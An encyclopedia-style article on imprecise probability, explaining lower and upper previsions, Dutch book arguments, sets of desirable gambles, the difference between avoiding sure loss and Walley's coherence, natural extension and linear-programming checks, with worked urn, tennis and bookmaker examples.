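# Avoiding sure loss and full coherence in imprecise probability

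## Bets, prices and sets of probabilities

Imprecise probability is a branch of probability theory and philosophy that deals with opinions too vague or poorly informed to justify an exact probability. Its best-known version, set out by the statistician Peter Walley in 1991, describes an agent's opinions by the most the agent would pay for an uncertain reward and the least it would accept to give one up. These two prices may differ. When they do, they can be judged by whether they avoid sure loss, or by a stricter standard that Walley called coherence. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about how much of coherence rationality requires.

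### Gambles and their prices

A gamble, the basic object of the theory, is a bounded function $f$ that gives a payoff $f(\omega)$ for each possible state of the world $\omega$. Payoffs are in units of utility, on a scale where each further unit counts for as much as the last. Miranda points out in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* that money fits such a scale only when the stakes are small compared with the agent's capital. The simplest gambles are bets on events. A bet on an event $A$, usually written $I_A$, pays 1 if $A$ happens and 0 if it does not.

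An agent that buys $f$ at price $x$ ends up with $f - x$, and an agent that sells it ends up with $x - f$. The agent's lower prevision for $f$, written $\underline{P}(f)$, is the highest price below which it commits to buy. Its upper prevision, $\overline{P}(f)$, is the lowest price above which it commits to sell. For a bet on an event, these two numbers are the event's lower and upper probability. The commitments don't cover the boundary prices themselves, so an agent with a lower prevision of 0.30 will buy at 0.29 and at 0.2999, but may or may not buy at 0.30.

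Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* gives the example of a contract that pays one euro if some proposition is true. An agent's highest buying price for it is 30 cents and its lowest selling price is 70 cents. These prices are commitments to trade, and the agent has made no commitment at prices between them. At 50 cents, for example, it is not obliged to buy, sell or abstain.

Selling a gamble is a way of buying one. If the agent sells $f$ for $x$, it holds $x - f(\omega)$ in each state. If it buys the gamble $-f$ for the price $-x$ (it takes on the obligation to pay $f$, and receives $x$ for doing so), it holds $-f(\omega) - (-x)$, which is the same amount. An agent that treats identical payoffs identically must therefore have

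$$\overline{P}(f) = -\underline{P}(-f).$$

For an event $A$, selling a bet on $A$ at $x$ gives the same net payoff, $x - I_A$, as buying a bet against $A$ at $1 - x$. The upper probability of $A$ is therefore 1 minus the lower probability of not-$A$. Every statement about selling prices can be translated into one about buying prices, so the theory needs only buying prices.

### How a Dutch book works

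In the older, classical theory, each gamble has one precise price at which the agent will both buy and sell. Frank Ramsey remarked in passing, in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could have a book made against him. Bruno de Finetti, working independently, identified degrees of belief with precise prices and showed that such prices expose the agent to a sure loss exactly when they violate the axioms of finitely additive probability, under which the probability that either of two mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is now called a Dutch book.

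Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which 30 are red and 70 are yellow or blue in unknown proportion, and someone is about to draw one. An agent names precise prices of 0.30 for a bet on yellow, 0.30 for a bet on blue, and 0.70 for a bet on "yellow or blue". An opponent buys the first two bets from the agent for a total of 0.60 and sells the agent the third for 0.70. If the ball is red, no bet pays. If it is yellow or blue, the agent pays out 1 on one of the bets it sold and collects 1 on the bet it bought. The agent therefore loses 0.10 whichever colour is drawn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a similar construction for each of the probability axioms, always using bets that the agent individually considers fair.

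The trick depends on the agent being willing to buy and sell at the same price. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, calls the requirement that everyone have such a price the "Bayesian dogma of precision".

### Declining both sides

*Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities* (Bradley, 2012) uses this urn, a variant of one that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961, to explain why a sensible person might have no such price. If the other 70 balls were all yellow, a bettor should pay up to 0.70 for a bet on yellow. When an unknown number of them are blue, the classical advice is to divide the 0.70 equally and price yellow and blue at 0.35 each. But then a bet on yellow is worth more than a bet on red, at 0.30, and many people prefer the bet on red.

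Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, adds that most people would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both this preference and the preference for red over blue, because the first implies that blue is more probable than red and the second implies the opposite. It is unclear how common this pattern is, since some experiments cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) find it less often than textbooks suggest. A rival explanation for the pattern is that people suspect anyone who offers them a bet of knowing something they do not.

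Whatever most people do, the case for allowing the behaviour rests on a distinction between the balance of the evidence and its weight. The balance is how far the evidence favours an event over its negation, and the weight is how much evidence there is. A bettor who knows that an urn holds two yellow balls in a hundred will pay little for a bet on yellow and a lot for a bet against it. At the 30/70 urn, a bettor may also pay little for a bet on yellow, but because there is too little evidence. That is also a reason to be careful about betting against yellow.

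Bradley shows what goes wrong if we assume that anyone who turns down one side of a bet must want the other. The example is an extreme bettor, whose prices Bradley does not recommend. She will pay nothing for a bet on yellow or a bet on blue, because there might be no balls of that colour. Under the assumption, since she will not pay 0.10 for a bet on yellow, she must pay 0.90 for a bet against it, and likewise for blue. She will also pay 0.60 for a bet against red, as 70 of the balls are not red. The three bets cost her 2.40. Whatever colour comes up, exactly two of them win, paying 2.00, so she loses 0.40. If she may decline both sides of a bet, she never buys the two bets at 0.90, and there is no Dutch book. Whether rationality lets her decline both is a separate dispute between those who require a precise price and those who do not.

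Declining both sides is different from being indifferent between them. A bettor who is indifferent about buying at 0.35 will buy if the price falls by a cent. The bettor at the urn may still have no preference after the price falls by a cent, or even by ten. Her preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good.

### The same opinion in three forms

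Suppose the bettor's opinion about the urn contains only what she knows of its contents. We can represent that opinion as a set of probability distributions. Halpern's set contains, for every $a$ between 0 and 0.7, the distribution that gives red probability 0.3, blue probability $a$, and yellow probability $0.7 - a$. Such a set, made up of the distributions compatible with the agent's prices, is called a credal set.

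The urn can have only 71 compositions, from no blue balls to 70, but the credal set also includes all the probabilities in between. The philosopher Isaac Levi insists on filling such gaps, so that the set contains every mixture of any two of its distributions. Bradley objects that someone who knows a coin is strongly biased, but not which way, can rule out a chance of one half, yet the filled-in set includes it. The dispute makes no difference to pricing gambles. Walley (1999) observes in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* that a set and its filled-in version generate the same lower previsions and the same preferences.

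The second form is the list of prices. Write a gamble on the urn as $(r, y, b)$, its payoffs if the ball is red, yellow or blue. A cautious buyer values it at its lowest expected payoff over the credal set, and a cautious seller at its highest:

$$\underline{P}(f) = 0.3r + 0.7\min(y,b), \qquad \overline{P}(f) = 0.3r + 0.7\max(y,b).$$

A bet on red has a lower and an upper probability of 0.3, so it has a precise price. Bets on yellow and on blue each have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 0.7. A bet on "yellow or blue" also has a precise price, 0.7.

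As with the prices that ruined the agent above, the price of the combined bet is not the sum of the prices of its parts. Here the mismatch is harmless, because an opponent who tried the same trick would lose 0.70. He would have to buy the bets on yellow and blue from the bettor at her selling prices, 1.40 for the pair, and then sell her "yellow or blue" for 0.70.

The third form drops prices and lists the gambles the bettor would accept in place of doing nothing. These are her desirable gambles, and $\mathcal{D}$ denotes the set of them. At the urn, $\mathcal{D}$ contains every gamble with $0.3r + 0.7\min(y,b) > 0$. It contains $(-1, 1, 1)$, which loses 1 on red and wins 1 otherwise. When the bettor declines both sides of a bet, neither the gamble nor its opposite is in $\mathcal{D}$. For example, $(-1, 3, 0)$ is not in it because there may be no yellow balls, and $(1, -3, 0)$ is not in it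 because there may be 70.

Each form yields the others. To get a buying price from $\mathcal{D}$, raise the price $x$ until $f - x$ is no longer acceptable:

$$\underline{P}(f) = \sup\{x : f - x \in \mathcal{D}\}.$$

The credal set obtained from $\mathcal{D}$ contains the distributions under which no desirable gamble has a negative expectation. The credal set obtained from the prices contains the distributions under which every gamble's expected payoff is at least its buying price. When the prices are coherent and cover all gambles, they correspond one to one with closed, convex credal sets. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) uses this correspondence to treat uncertain random processes, with linear programming to find the lowest expectation.

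This works when the agent prices gambles, but fails if it prices only bets on events, as another pair of examples from Halpern shows. One bag of 100 marbles contains at most 50 yellow and at most 50 blue. Another contains exactly as many blue marbles as yellow. Every event has the same lower and upper probability for the two bags, but a gamble that wins 1 on blue and loses 1 on yellow distinguishes them. Its expected payoff is exactly 0 for the second bag. For the first it could be as low as −0.5, so a cautious agent would want to be paid 0.5 to take it. A price for this gamble can therefore express the judgement that blue is at least as probable as yellow, which lower probabilities cannot express.

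### Axioms for desirable gambles

In the standard account, four axioms determine which sets of gambles a rational agent may find desirable. In these axioms, $\inf f$ and $\sup f$ are the lowest and highest payoffs of $f$, or the limits its payoffs approach without reaching them.

1. Accept sure gains: if $\inf f > 0$, then $f \in \mathcal{D}$.
2. Reject sure losses: if $\sup f < 0$, then $f \notin \mathcal{D}$.
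3. Scale: if $f \in \mathcal{D}$ and $\lambda > 0$, then $\lambda f \in \mathcal{D}$.
4. Combine: $\mathcal{D}$ contains the sum $f + g$ whenever it contains both $f$ and $g$.

Few people dispute the first two axioms. The other two, as Wheeler notes, assume that utility is linear, so doubling a gamble doubles both the good and the bad in it, and one gamble does not change what another is worth. The fourth is the combination principle, and much of the dispute over coherence is about it. Some consequences follow only from combining the axioms. For instance, an agent that accepts $f$ must also accept any $g$ that pays at least some fixed amount more in every state, because $g$ is the sum of $f$ and a sure gain.

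Versions of the list differ on which boundary gambles the agent must accept or refuse. A free ticket that pays 1 on yellow is not a sure gain, since the ball may be red or blue, and the set $\mathcal{D}$ given above for the urn leaves it out. Walley's 1999 axioms are stricter and require the agent to accept any gamble that might win and cannot lose, and to refuse any that might lose and cannot win. The difference does not affect buying prices, which don't depend on whether the agent accepts boundary gambles, but it matters when an agent has to revise its opinions after an event to which it had given probability zero.

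### From one condition to two

In 1961 Cedric Smith proposed measuring the strength of a person's beliefs by the odds at which they would bet, and held that the resulting probabilities lie within intervals and have no exact values. Peter Williams extended de Finetti's approach to lower and upper previsions in 1975. According to *Notes on desirability and conditional lower previsions*, he also introduced all the main modern ideas in the theory of desirable gambles. Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) developed this work into a general theory of inference and decision.

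De Finetti needed only one condition. If an agent has a precise price for every gamble, prices that avoid sure loss are also consistent with one another, as results in Miranda's survey imply, and de Finetti called such prices coherent. With separate buying and selling prices, an agent can avoid sure loss even though its prices are inconsistent, and Walley used "coherent" only for the stronger property. An agent avoids sure loss if no finite combination of the trades it has committed itself to leaves it worse off, by at least some fixed amount, in every state. It is coherent if, in addition, its other commitments never imply that it should pay more for a gamble than the buying price it has named.

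A bettor at the urn might pay up to 0.70 for a bet against red, yet refuse to commit to selling a bet on red for less than 0.40. No opponent can use these prices to guarantee her a loss. But she has in effect already agreed to sell the bet on red at 0.35, because that is the same trade as buying the bet against red at 0.65.

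## How prices can avoid sure loss and still be incoherent

The simplest form of incoherence is setting two different prices for what is really one trade. Prices for several gambles can also be incoherent together, even when each looks reasonable. Suppose that exactly one of three outcomes, $a$, $b$ and $c$, will occur. An agent will pay up to 0.3 for a bet on $a$, up to 0.3 for a bet on $b$, and up to 0.5 for a bet on "$a$ or $b$", and has named no selling prices. These prices avoid sure loss but are not coherent.

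### The test for sure loss

Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the set of gambles that the agent has priced. Any set will do, so $\mathcal{K}$ may contain two gambles without containing their sum. The agent's lower prevision $\underline{P}$ avoids sure loss if

$$\sup_{\omega}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\,[f_i(\omega)-\underline{P}(f_i)]\ \ge\ 0$$

for every finite selection $f_1,\dots,f_n$ from $\mathcal{K}$, repeats allowed.

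Each bracket is the agent's net gain, in state $\omega$, from buying $f_i$ at its lower prevision. The sum is the net gain from buying the whole selection, and the supremum is that gain in the best state for the agent. The condition therefore fails only if some set of purchases loses money even in the best case.

Strictly, the agent has committed only to prices below $\underline{P}(f_i)$, but this makes no difference. If the supremum is $-s$, an opponent can offer each of the $n$ gambles for $s/2n$ less than its lower prevision, and the agent still loses at least $s/2$ in every state. The supremum matters when there are infinitely many states, because a combination can then lose something in every state without always losing at least some fixed amount. A combination that loses $1/k$ in state $k$ has a supremum of 0, so it doesn't count as a sure loss.

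Many statements of the condition multiply each bracket by a stake $\lambda_i \ge 0$. De Cooman and Miranda (2008) point out in *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* that the versions with and without stakes are equivalent. Repeating a bracket already gives it a whole-number stake, rescaling turns whole-number stakes into fractions, and a sure loss remains a sure loss if the stakes change by a small enough amount.

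The agent's three purchases have these results:

| Purchase | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on $a$ for 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Bet on $b$ for 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Bet on "$a$ or $b$" for 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

There are infinitely many selections, but one probability distribution is enough to check them all. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ have probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the bets on $a$ and on $b$ each have an expected payoff of 0.4 and a price of 0.3, and the bet on "$a$ or $b$" has an expected payoff of 0.8 and a price of 0.5. Every purchase has a positive expected profit, so every sum of purchases does too. A sum with a positive expectation cannot be negative in all three states, so the agent avoids sure loss.

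### The test for coherence

The lower prevision $\underline{P}$ is coherent if

$$\sup_{\omega}\ \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,[f_i(\omega)-\underline{P}(f_i)]\ -\ m\,[f_0(\omega)-\underline{P}(f_0)]\Big\}\ \ge\ 0$$

for every finite selection $f_1,\dots,f_n$ from $\mathcal{K}$, which may be empty, every $f_0$ in $\mathcal{K}$, and every whole number $m \ge 0$. With $m = 0$ this is the test for sure loss, so every coherent lower prevision avoids sure loss.

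The new term, $m[f_0 - \underline{P}(f_0)]$, is the net gain from buying $m$ copies of $f_0$ at its lower prevision, and subtracting it compares that purchase with the selection. If the supremum is negative, the $m$ copies yield a larger net gain than the selection in every state, by at least some fixed amount. The agent could then pay slightly more for each copy of $f_0$ and still do at least as well as with the selection, which it is committed to buying. Its other commitments therefore imply a higher buying price for $f_0$ than the one it named.

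The agent's prices fail this test because of the price for "$a$ or $b$". Buying the bets on $a$ and $b$ separately yields 0.4, 0.4 and −0.6 in the three states. Buying the combined bet yields 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the separate bets yield 0.1 less in every state. The agent will pay up to 0.6 for the pair but only 0.5 for the combined bet, even though both pay out exactly the same amount.

No opponent can collect this 0.1. Subtracting a purchase at 0.5 amounts to making a sale at 0.5, and the agent in the example never agreed to sell. It has committed itself only to buying the combined bet below 0.5. Pelessoni and Vicig draw the same distinction in *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, where avoiding sure loss involves only bets in favour of gambles, while coherence adds a bet against at most one of them.

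Suppose the agent's selling price for the combined bet is also 0.5. An opponent buys the combined bet from the agent for 0.5 and sells it the separate bets for a total of 0.6. If $a$ or $b$ occurs, the agent collects 1 and pays out 1, and if $c$ occurs, no bet pays, so the agent loses 0.1 in every case. (The agent is committed only to prices strictly better for it than these, so the opponent might have to trade at 0.501, 0.299 and 0.299, for a profit of 0.097.) The arithmetic is the same as in the coherence test, but here the agent is committed to every trade. A selling price of 0.6 or more would have prevented the sure loss.

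An agent that revises its prices to avoid a sure loss can easily leave them incoherent. Miranda (2012), in *Coherent lower previsions*, prices bets on whether Federer, Nadal, Djokovic or somebody else will win the US Open tennis tournament. Buying prices of 0.45, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.05 add up to 1.05, which guarantees a loss because exactly one of the four bets will pay 1. Lowering Nadal's price to 0.15 and Djokovic's to 0.30 brings the total to 0.95 and removes the sure loss. The prices are still incoherent, because the agent's selling price of 0.25 for the bet on Nadal is too high. Buying the other three bets for 0.80 has the same result in every state as selling the bet on Nadal for 0.20, so the agent is already committed to selling it at any price above 0.20.

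### Natural extension

Natural extension carries out all such corrections at once. For any gamble $f$, whether or not the agent has priced it, let

$$\underline{E}(f)=\sup\Big\{x:\ f-x\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,[f_i-\underline{P}(f_i)]\ \text{ for some } f_i\in\mathcal{K},\ \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\},$$

where the inequality has to hold in every state. On the right of the inequality is a combination of trades to which the agent is committed. Buying $f$ for $x$ does at least as well, so the agent should be willing to do that too. De Cooman and Miranda describe $\underline{E}(f)$ as the highest price an agent can be forced to pay for $f$ by a suitable combination of the trades it is committed to accept.

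Combining a bet on $a$ with a bet on $b$ raises the price of the bet on "$a$ or $b$" to 0.6. No combination of the agent's committed trades can raise it further, because the distribution $(0.3, 0.3, 0.4)$ fits all three of the agent's prices and gives "$a$ or $b$" a probability of exactly 0.6. Under that distribution, buying the bet at 0.61 would have a negative expectation, but no combination of the committed trades has one. The prices for $a$ and $b$ stay at 0.3. The extension also prices gambles that the agent never considered, such as a gamble that pays 2 on $a$ and 1 on $b$, which gets a buying price of 0.9, and a bet on $c$, which gets a selling price of 0.4.

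Natural extension can repair incoherent prices only if they avoid sure loss. In that case, $\underline{E}$ is the smallest coherent lower prevision that is nowhere below the prices, and it leaves them unchanged if they are already coherent. If the prices incur a sure loss, $\underline{E}(f)$ is infinite for every gamble $f$. For example, the agent that also sells the combined bet at 0.5 is committed to trades that lose 0.1 in every state. A thousand copies of these trades lose 100 in every state, so paying 100 for a bet on $a$ is an improvement on them.

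Natural extension repairs the prices by raising them, but they can also be lowered. In *Characterizing coherence, correcting incoherence*, Quaeghebeur considers raising them appropriate when the person who gave them agrees to it, since it makes implied commitments explicit. Otherwise a downward correction may be more acceptable. He proposes finding all the coherent price lists that are nowhere above the original and cannot be raised further without exceeding it or becoming incoherent, then taking the lowest price that any of them gives each gamble. In the example, these lists keep 0.5 for the combined bet and divide 0.5 between $a$ and $b$, with neither getting more than 0.3. The lowest price for each is 0.2, so the downward correction is 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, where natural extension gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The failed test showed that the three prices don't fit together, but not which of them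 was wrong. Quaeghebeur's method also works on prices that incur a sure loss.

### Which probability distributions fit the prices

One can restate both conditions in terms of the agent's credal set, written $\mathcal{M}(\underline{P})$: the distributions under which no purchase at its prices has a negative expectation. (When there are infinitely many states, these are probabilities that need only be finitely additive.) De Cooman and Miranda state two theorems, whose proofs are in Walley's 1991 book:

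- $\underline{P}$ avoids sure loss if and only if $\mathcal{M}(\underline{P})$ is not empty.
- $\underline{P}$ is coherent exactly when each price on the agent's list equals the lowest expected payoff that any distribution in $\mathcal{M}(\underline{P})$ gives the gamble. This makes $\underline{P}$ the set's lower envelope.

One half of each theorem is easy to prove. If at least one distribution fits the prices, every combination of purchases has an expectation of at least 0 under it, so none can lose in every state. The earlier argument with $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$ used this reasoning. The proof for coherence uses a distribution in the set that gives $f_0$ an expected payoff of exactly $\underline{P}(f_0)$. Under this distribution, the subtracted term in the coherence test has expectation 0 and the rest has an expectation of at least 0, so the total cannot be negative in every state. The other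 half of each theorem requires showing that when no suitable distribution exists, some combination of gambles fails the test. With finitely many states, this follows from the theory of linear programming.

The agent's credal set contains the distributions with $p_a \ge 0.3$, $p_b \ge 0.3$ and $p_a + p_b \ge 0.5$. The last inequality is redundant because the first two imply $p_a + p_b \ge 0.6$. The set is a triangle with corners $(0.3, 0.3, 0.4)$, $(0.7, 0.3, 0)$ and $(0.3, 0.7, 0)$. Over this triangle, the lowest probabilities of $a$ and $b$ are both 0.3, which matches the agent's prices. The lowest probability of "$a$ or $b$" is 0.6, but the agent's price for it is 0.5.

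An agent that had named 0.6 would have the same triangle. De Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda (2008), in *n-Monotone exact functionals*, show more generally that a lower prevision that avoids sure loss has the same credal set as its natural extension. Recording an agent's opinion as a set of probabilities therefore corrects any incoherent prices, so the incoherence can be found only in the prices themselves.

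The gap between the conditions also has a shape. Quaeghebeur treats each possible list of prices for a finite set of gambles as a point in space. The lists that avoid sure loss fill an unbounded region with flat sides, and the coherent lists fill a bounded one inside it. Suppose an agent's prices for $a$, $b$ and "$a$ or $b$" are $x$, $y$ and $z$. They avoid sure loss if none of them is above 1 and $x + y \le 1$. They are coherent if $x$ and $y$ are at least 0 and

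$$x + y \ \le\ z \ \le\ 1.$$

These coherent lists form a tetrahedron, and the point $(0.3, 0.3, 0.5)$ lies just outside it.

### How little avoiding sure loss requires

The larger region has no lower limit because lowering a buying price only removes commitments, which cannot create a sure loss. As Pelessoni and Vicig note, a lower prevision that avoids sure loss may price a gamble below its lowest possible payoff. For instance, an agent may refuse to pay more than 40 cents for a guaranteed euro. It may also pay up to 0.3 for a bet on $a$ but only up to 0.1 for a bet on "$a$ or $b$", even though the second bet pays whenever the first does. Neither example exposes the agent to a sure loss, but coherence rules out both. The price of the euro fails the simplest case of the coherence test, with an empty selection and $m = 1$, because $-(1 - 0.4) = -0.6$ is negative.

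In the extreme case, an agent avoids sure loss by refusing everything, even free money. Coherence requires an agent to accept sure gains, but it doesn't require the agent to take any risk. An agent that accepts sure gains and refuses every bet that could lose prices each gamble at its lowest possible payoff, $\underline{P}(f) = \inf f$. It pays up to a euro for a certain euro and nothing for a bet on $a$. This lower prevision, called vacuous, is coherent, and its credal set contains every distribution. De Cooman and Miranda regard it as the right model for an agent that knows nothing about the outcome.

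Miranda's lists of the consequences of each condition make it clear where the extra strength lies. Suppose $f$ pays at least $\mu$ more than $g$ in every state. If the agent avoids sure loss, its selling price for $f$ is at least $\mu$ above its buying price for $g$:

$$\overline{P}(f)\ \ge\ \underline{P}(g)+\mu.$$

If it is coherent, the same holds with the buying price of $f$ on the left. Avoiding sure loss keeps buying prices from rising too far above selling prices, and places no other limit on how buying prices relate to one another. Coherence relates them directly. When the agent has priced every gamble, coherence is equivalent to three axioms, for all gambles $f$ and $g$ and every $\lambda > 0$:

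1. $\underline{P}(f) \ge \inf f$.
2. $\underline{P}(\lambda f) = \lambda\,\underline{P}(f)$.
3. $\underline{P}(f+g) \ge \underline{P}(f) + \underline{P}(g)$.

The agent that pays 0.5 for "$a$ or $b$" violates the third, since 0.5 is less than 0.3 + 0.3.

A buying price can also be incoherent because it is too high. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2018), in *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss*, give the range of buying prices that an agent with coherent prices can set for one more gamble. The agent avoids sure loss at any price up to the selling price that natural extension gives the new gamble. For coherence, the new price must be at least the natural extension's buying price, and low enough not to imply a higher price for any of the old gambles. If an agent has priced only the bets on $a$ and $b$, at 0.3 each, it can add "$a$ or $b$" at any price up to 1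 without a sure loss, and coherently at any price from 0.6 to 1. For a gamble that pays 2 on $a$, any price up to 1.4 avoids sure loss, but only 0.6 is coherent. Paying 1 for that gamble would amount to paying 0.5 for a bet on $a$, which the agent has priced at 0.3.

Pelessoni and Vicig consider avoiding sure loss simpler to check than coherence but too weak in many respects, and they study conditions between the two. A further question is why a rational agent should have to satisfy coherence, since nobody can make a guaranteed profit from prices that are incoherent but avoid sure loss.

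### Why the gap closes for precise prices

With precise prices there is nothing between the two conditions. Suppose that whenever the agent has priced $f$ it has also priced $-f$, and that $\underline{P}(-f) = -\underline{P}(f)$, so that it buys and sells at the same price. Then

$$-[f_0-\underline{P}(f_0)]\ =\ (-f_0)-\underline{P}(-f_0).$$

The left side is the term that coherence adds to the test for sure loss. The right side is the result of buying $-f_0$, which the agent is already committed to buying. Every combination in the coherence test is therefore also in the test for sure loss, so a lower prevision of this kind that passes either test passes both.

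An agent with precise prices of 0.3 for $a$ and 0.3 for $b$ must have a precise price of 0.6 for "$a$ or $b$". At 0.5 it loses 0.1 for certain, as shown above. At 0.7 it also loses 0.1 for certain, just as the agent that named precise prices at the urn did.

Precise prices can easily lead to a sure loss, as an exercise in Miranda's slides shows. An agent prices every gamble halfway between its lowest and highest payoffs, and uses that price for both buying and selling. With three possible outcomes, the bets on $a$, $b$ and $c$ then cost 0.5 each. The agent pays 1.5 for all three and gets back 1 whichever outcome occurs.

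The theorem needs the agent to have priced the opposite of every gamble on its list. An example in Miranda's survey makes clear why. It has five states and four gambles, all priced at 0:

| Gamble | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| $g_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| $g_3$ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $g_4$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are coherent as buying prices. The distribution that makes $x_1$ certain gives $g_3$ an expected payoff of 1 and the other three gambles 0. The distribution that makes $x_2$ certain gives $g_4$ an expected payoff of 1 and the others 0. Both distributions fit the prices, and every gamble has an expected payoff of 0 under at least one of them. The zeros are also coherent as selling prices, because of two distributions that divide all the probability between $x_4$ and $x_5$. With two thirds on $x_4$,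 $g_1$ has an expected payoff of 0 and $g_2$ has −1. With two thirds on $x_5$, $g_1$ has −1 and $g_2$ has 0. In both cases $g_3$ and $g_4$ pay nothing.

Yet $g_1 + g_2 - g_3 - g_4$ is −1 in every state. An agent that both buys and sells at 0 can be led to buy $g_1$ and $g_2$, sell $g_3$ and $g_4$, and lose 1 whatever happens. Its prices are therefore not a linear prevision, meaning they are not the expectations of any probability distribution. Neither reading reveals the problem, because the coherence test for buying prices allows the sale of only one gamble, the test for selling prices allows the purchase of only one, and this trade requires two purchases and two sales. If the agent's list also includes $-g_3$ and $-g_4$, priced at 0, the losing combination is made up entirely of purchases, and the ordinary test for sure loss detects it.

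### Checking prices with linear programs

When there are finitely many states and gambles, a computer can check both conditions by linear programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Write $g_i = f_i - \underline{P}(f_i)$ for the result of buying $f_i$ at its lower prevision. The check for sure loss given by Nakharutai and colleagues is to

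$$\text{minimise } \alpha \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i}\lambda_i\, g_i(\omega)\le \alpha\ \text{ for every } \omega,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0.$$

The $\lambda_i$ are stakes chosen by an opponent, and $\alpha$ is an upper limit on what the agent can win, which the opponent tries to minimize. Stakes of zero give $\alpha = 0$, and the opponent can do no better if the agent avoids sure loss. If some stakes make $\alpha$ negative, the opponent can scale them up without limit, so $\alpha$ has no minimum. An iterative solver can therefore stop at the first negative value it finds.

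Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual is to find probabilities $p(\omega) \ge 0$ that add up to 1 and satisfy

$$\sum_{\omega}p(\omega)\,g_i(\omega)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every } i.$$

A solution is a distribution in the credal set, such as $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$ in the example. By standard duality theory, either such a distribution exists or the opponent can choose stakes that guarantee a profit, but not both. This proves the remaining half of the theorem on avoiding sure loss.

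To find the natural extension of a gamble $f$, one has to

$$\text{maximise } \gamma \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i}\lambda_i\, g_i(\omega)+\gamma\le f(\omega)\ \text{ for every } \omega,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0.$$

For the bet on "$a$ or $b$", the solution has stakes of 1 on each of $a$ and $b$ and 0 on the combined bet, with $\gamma = 0.6$. Prices are coherent if this calculation returns the original price for every gamble on the list. Checking coherence therefore takes more work than checking for sure loss. Quaeghebeur counts one linear program for avoiding sure loss and, for coherence, one more than the number of gambles, or four in the example.

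Neither check is difficult by modern standards. Nakharutai and colleagues timed three solution methods on random problems with between 2 and 256 gambles and between 2 and 256 outcomes, repeating each size 1,000 times. The methods performed about equally on small problems, but on large ones their improved version of the primal-dual method, which works on a program and its dual together, was at least three times as fast as the others. Most of their test cases that avoided sure loss had coherent prices, and the timings hardly changed when they lowered the prices to make them incoherent.

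These checks can be applied to bookmakers' odds, with the bookmaker as the agent. Nakharutai, Caiado and Troffaes (2019), in *Evaluating betting odds and free coupons using desirability*, take a football match with odds of 3/4 on a win, 13/5 on a draw and 16/5 on a loss. At 3/4, a customer who stakes 4 gets back 7 if the bet wins, so a bet that returns 1 costs 4/7, or about 0.571. The corresponding prices for a draw and a loss are 0.278 and 0.238. The bookmaker avoids sure loss because the three prices add up to 1.087, which is more than 1. The natural extension of these odds gives "win or draw" a selling price of 0.849, the sum of the separate prices. If the bookmaker also sold a ticket on "win or draw" for 0.90, its prices would be incoherent, because customers could get the same return for 0.849 by buying the two bets separately, but no customer could use them to make a sure profit.

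Free coupons are riskier for the bookmaker. A coupon gives a new customer a stake to bet with, which adds a gamble to those the bookmaker has agreed to accept. This gamble creates a sure loss exactly when the bookmaker's expected gain from it is negative under every distribution that fits the odds. In the real odds the three authors examined, the bookmaker avoided sure loss until the coupons were included. A customer could then combine bets for a guaranteed gain.

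## The view that a rational agent has a single price for each bet

A bookmaker protects itself by selling bets for more than it would pay for them, but many decisions leave no room for such a margin. A doctor must operate or not, and either way she takes one side of a bet on the patient's condition. People who think that a rational agent has a precise price for every bet can argue from cases like this. Suppose someone offers an agent the same bet at a series of prices, and it must buy or sell at each one. If it buys at low prices and sells at high ones, it switches somewhere in between. The switching price then functions as a precise price, even if the agent denies having one.

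### De Finetti's scheme

De Finetti's argument shows why these prices have to fit together. In his scheme, as Wheeler sets it out, the agent names a price $\mu_i$ for each of a finite number of gambles $f_i$. An opponent then chooses a number $c_i$ for each gamble, and the agent ends up with

$$\sum_i c_i\,(f_i-\mu_i).$$

If $c_i$ is positive, the agent buys $c_i$ units of the gamble at its named price. If $c_i$ is negative, the agent sells $|c_i|$ units at the same price.

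If two events $A$ and $B$ cannot both occur, the agent avoids sure loss only if its price $r$ for "$A$ or $B$" equals the sum of its prices $p$ for $A$ and $q$ for $B$. If $r<p+q$, the opponent can choose stakes of 1 on $A$, 1 on $B$ and −1 on "$A$ or $B$". The payoffs cancel, and the agent is left with $r-p-q$, which is negative, whatever happens. If $r>p+q$, the opponent reverses the signs of the stakes, and the agent is left with $p+q-r$, which is also negative. Similarly, to avoid sure loss, the agent must price a gamble that always pays 1 at exactly 1.

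John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955 that additive prices avoid sure loss, at least when the opponent can combine only finitely many bets. They avoid it because they are the expectations of some probability distribution. Without this result, the sure losses that follow from non-additive prices would be a poor reason to have additive ones.

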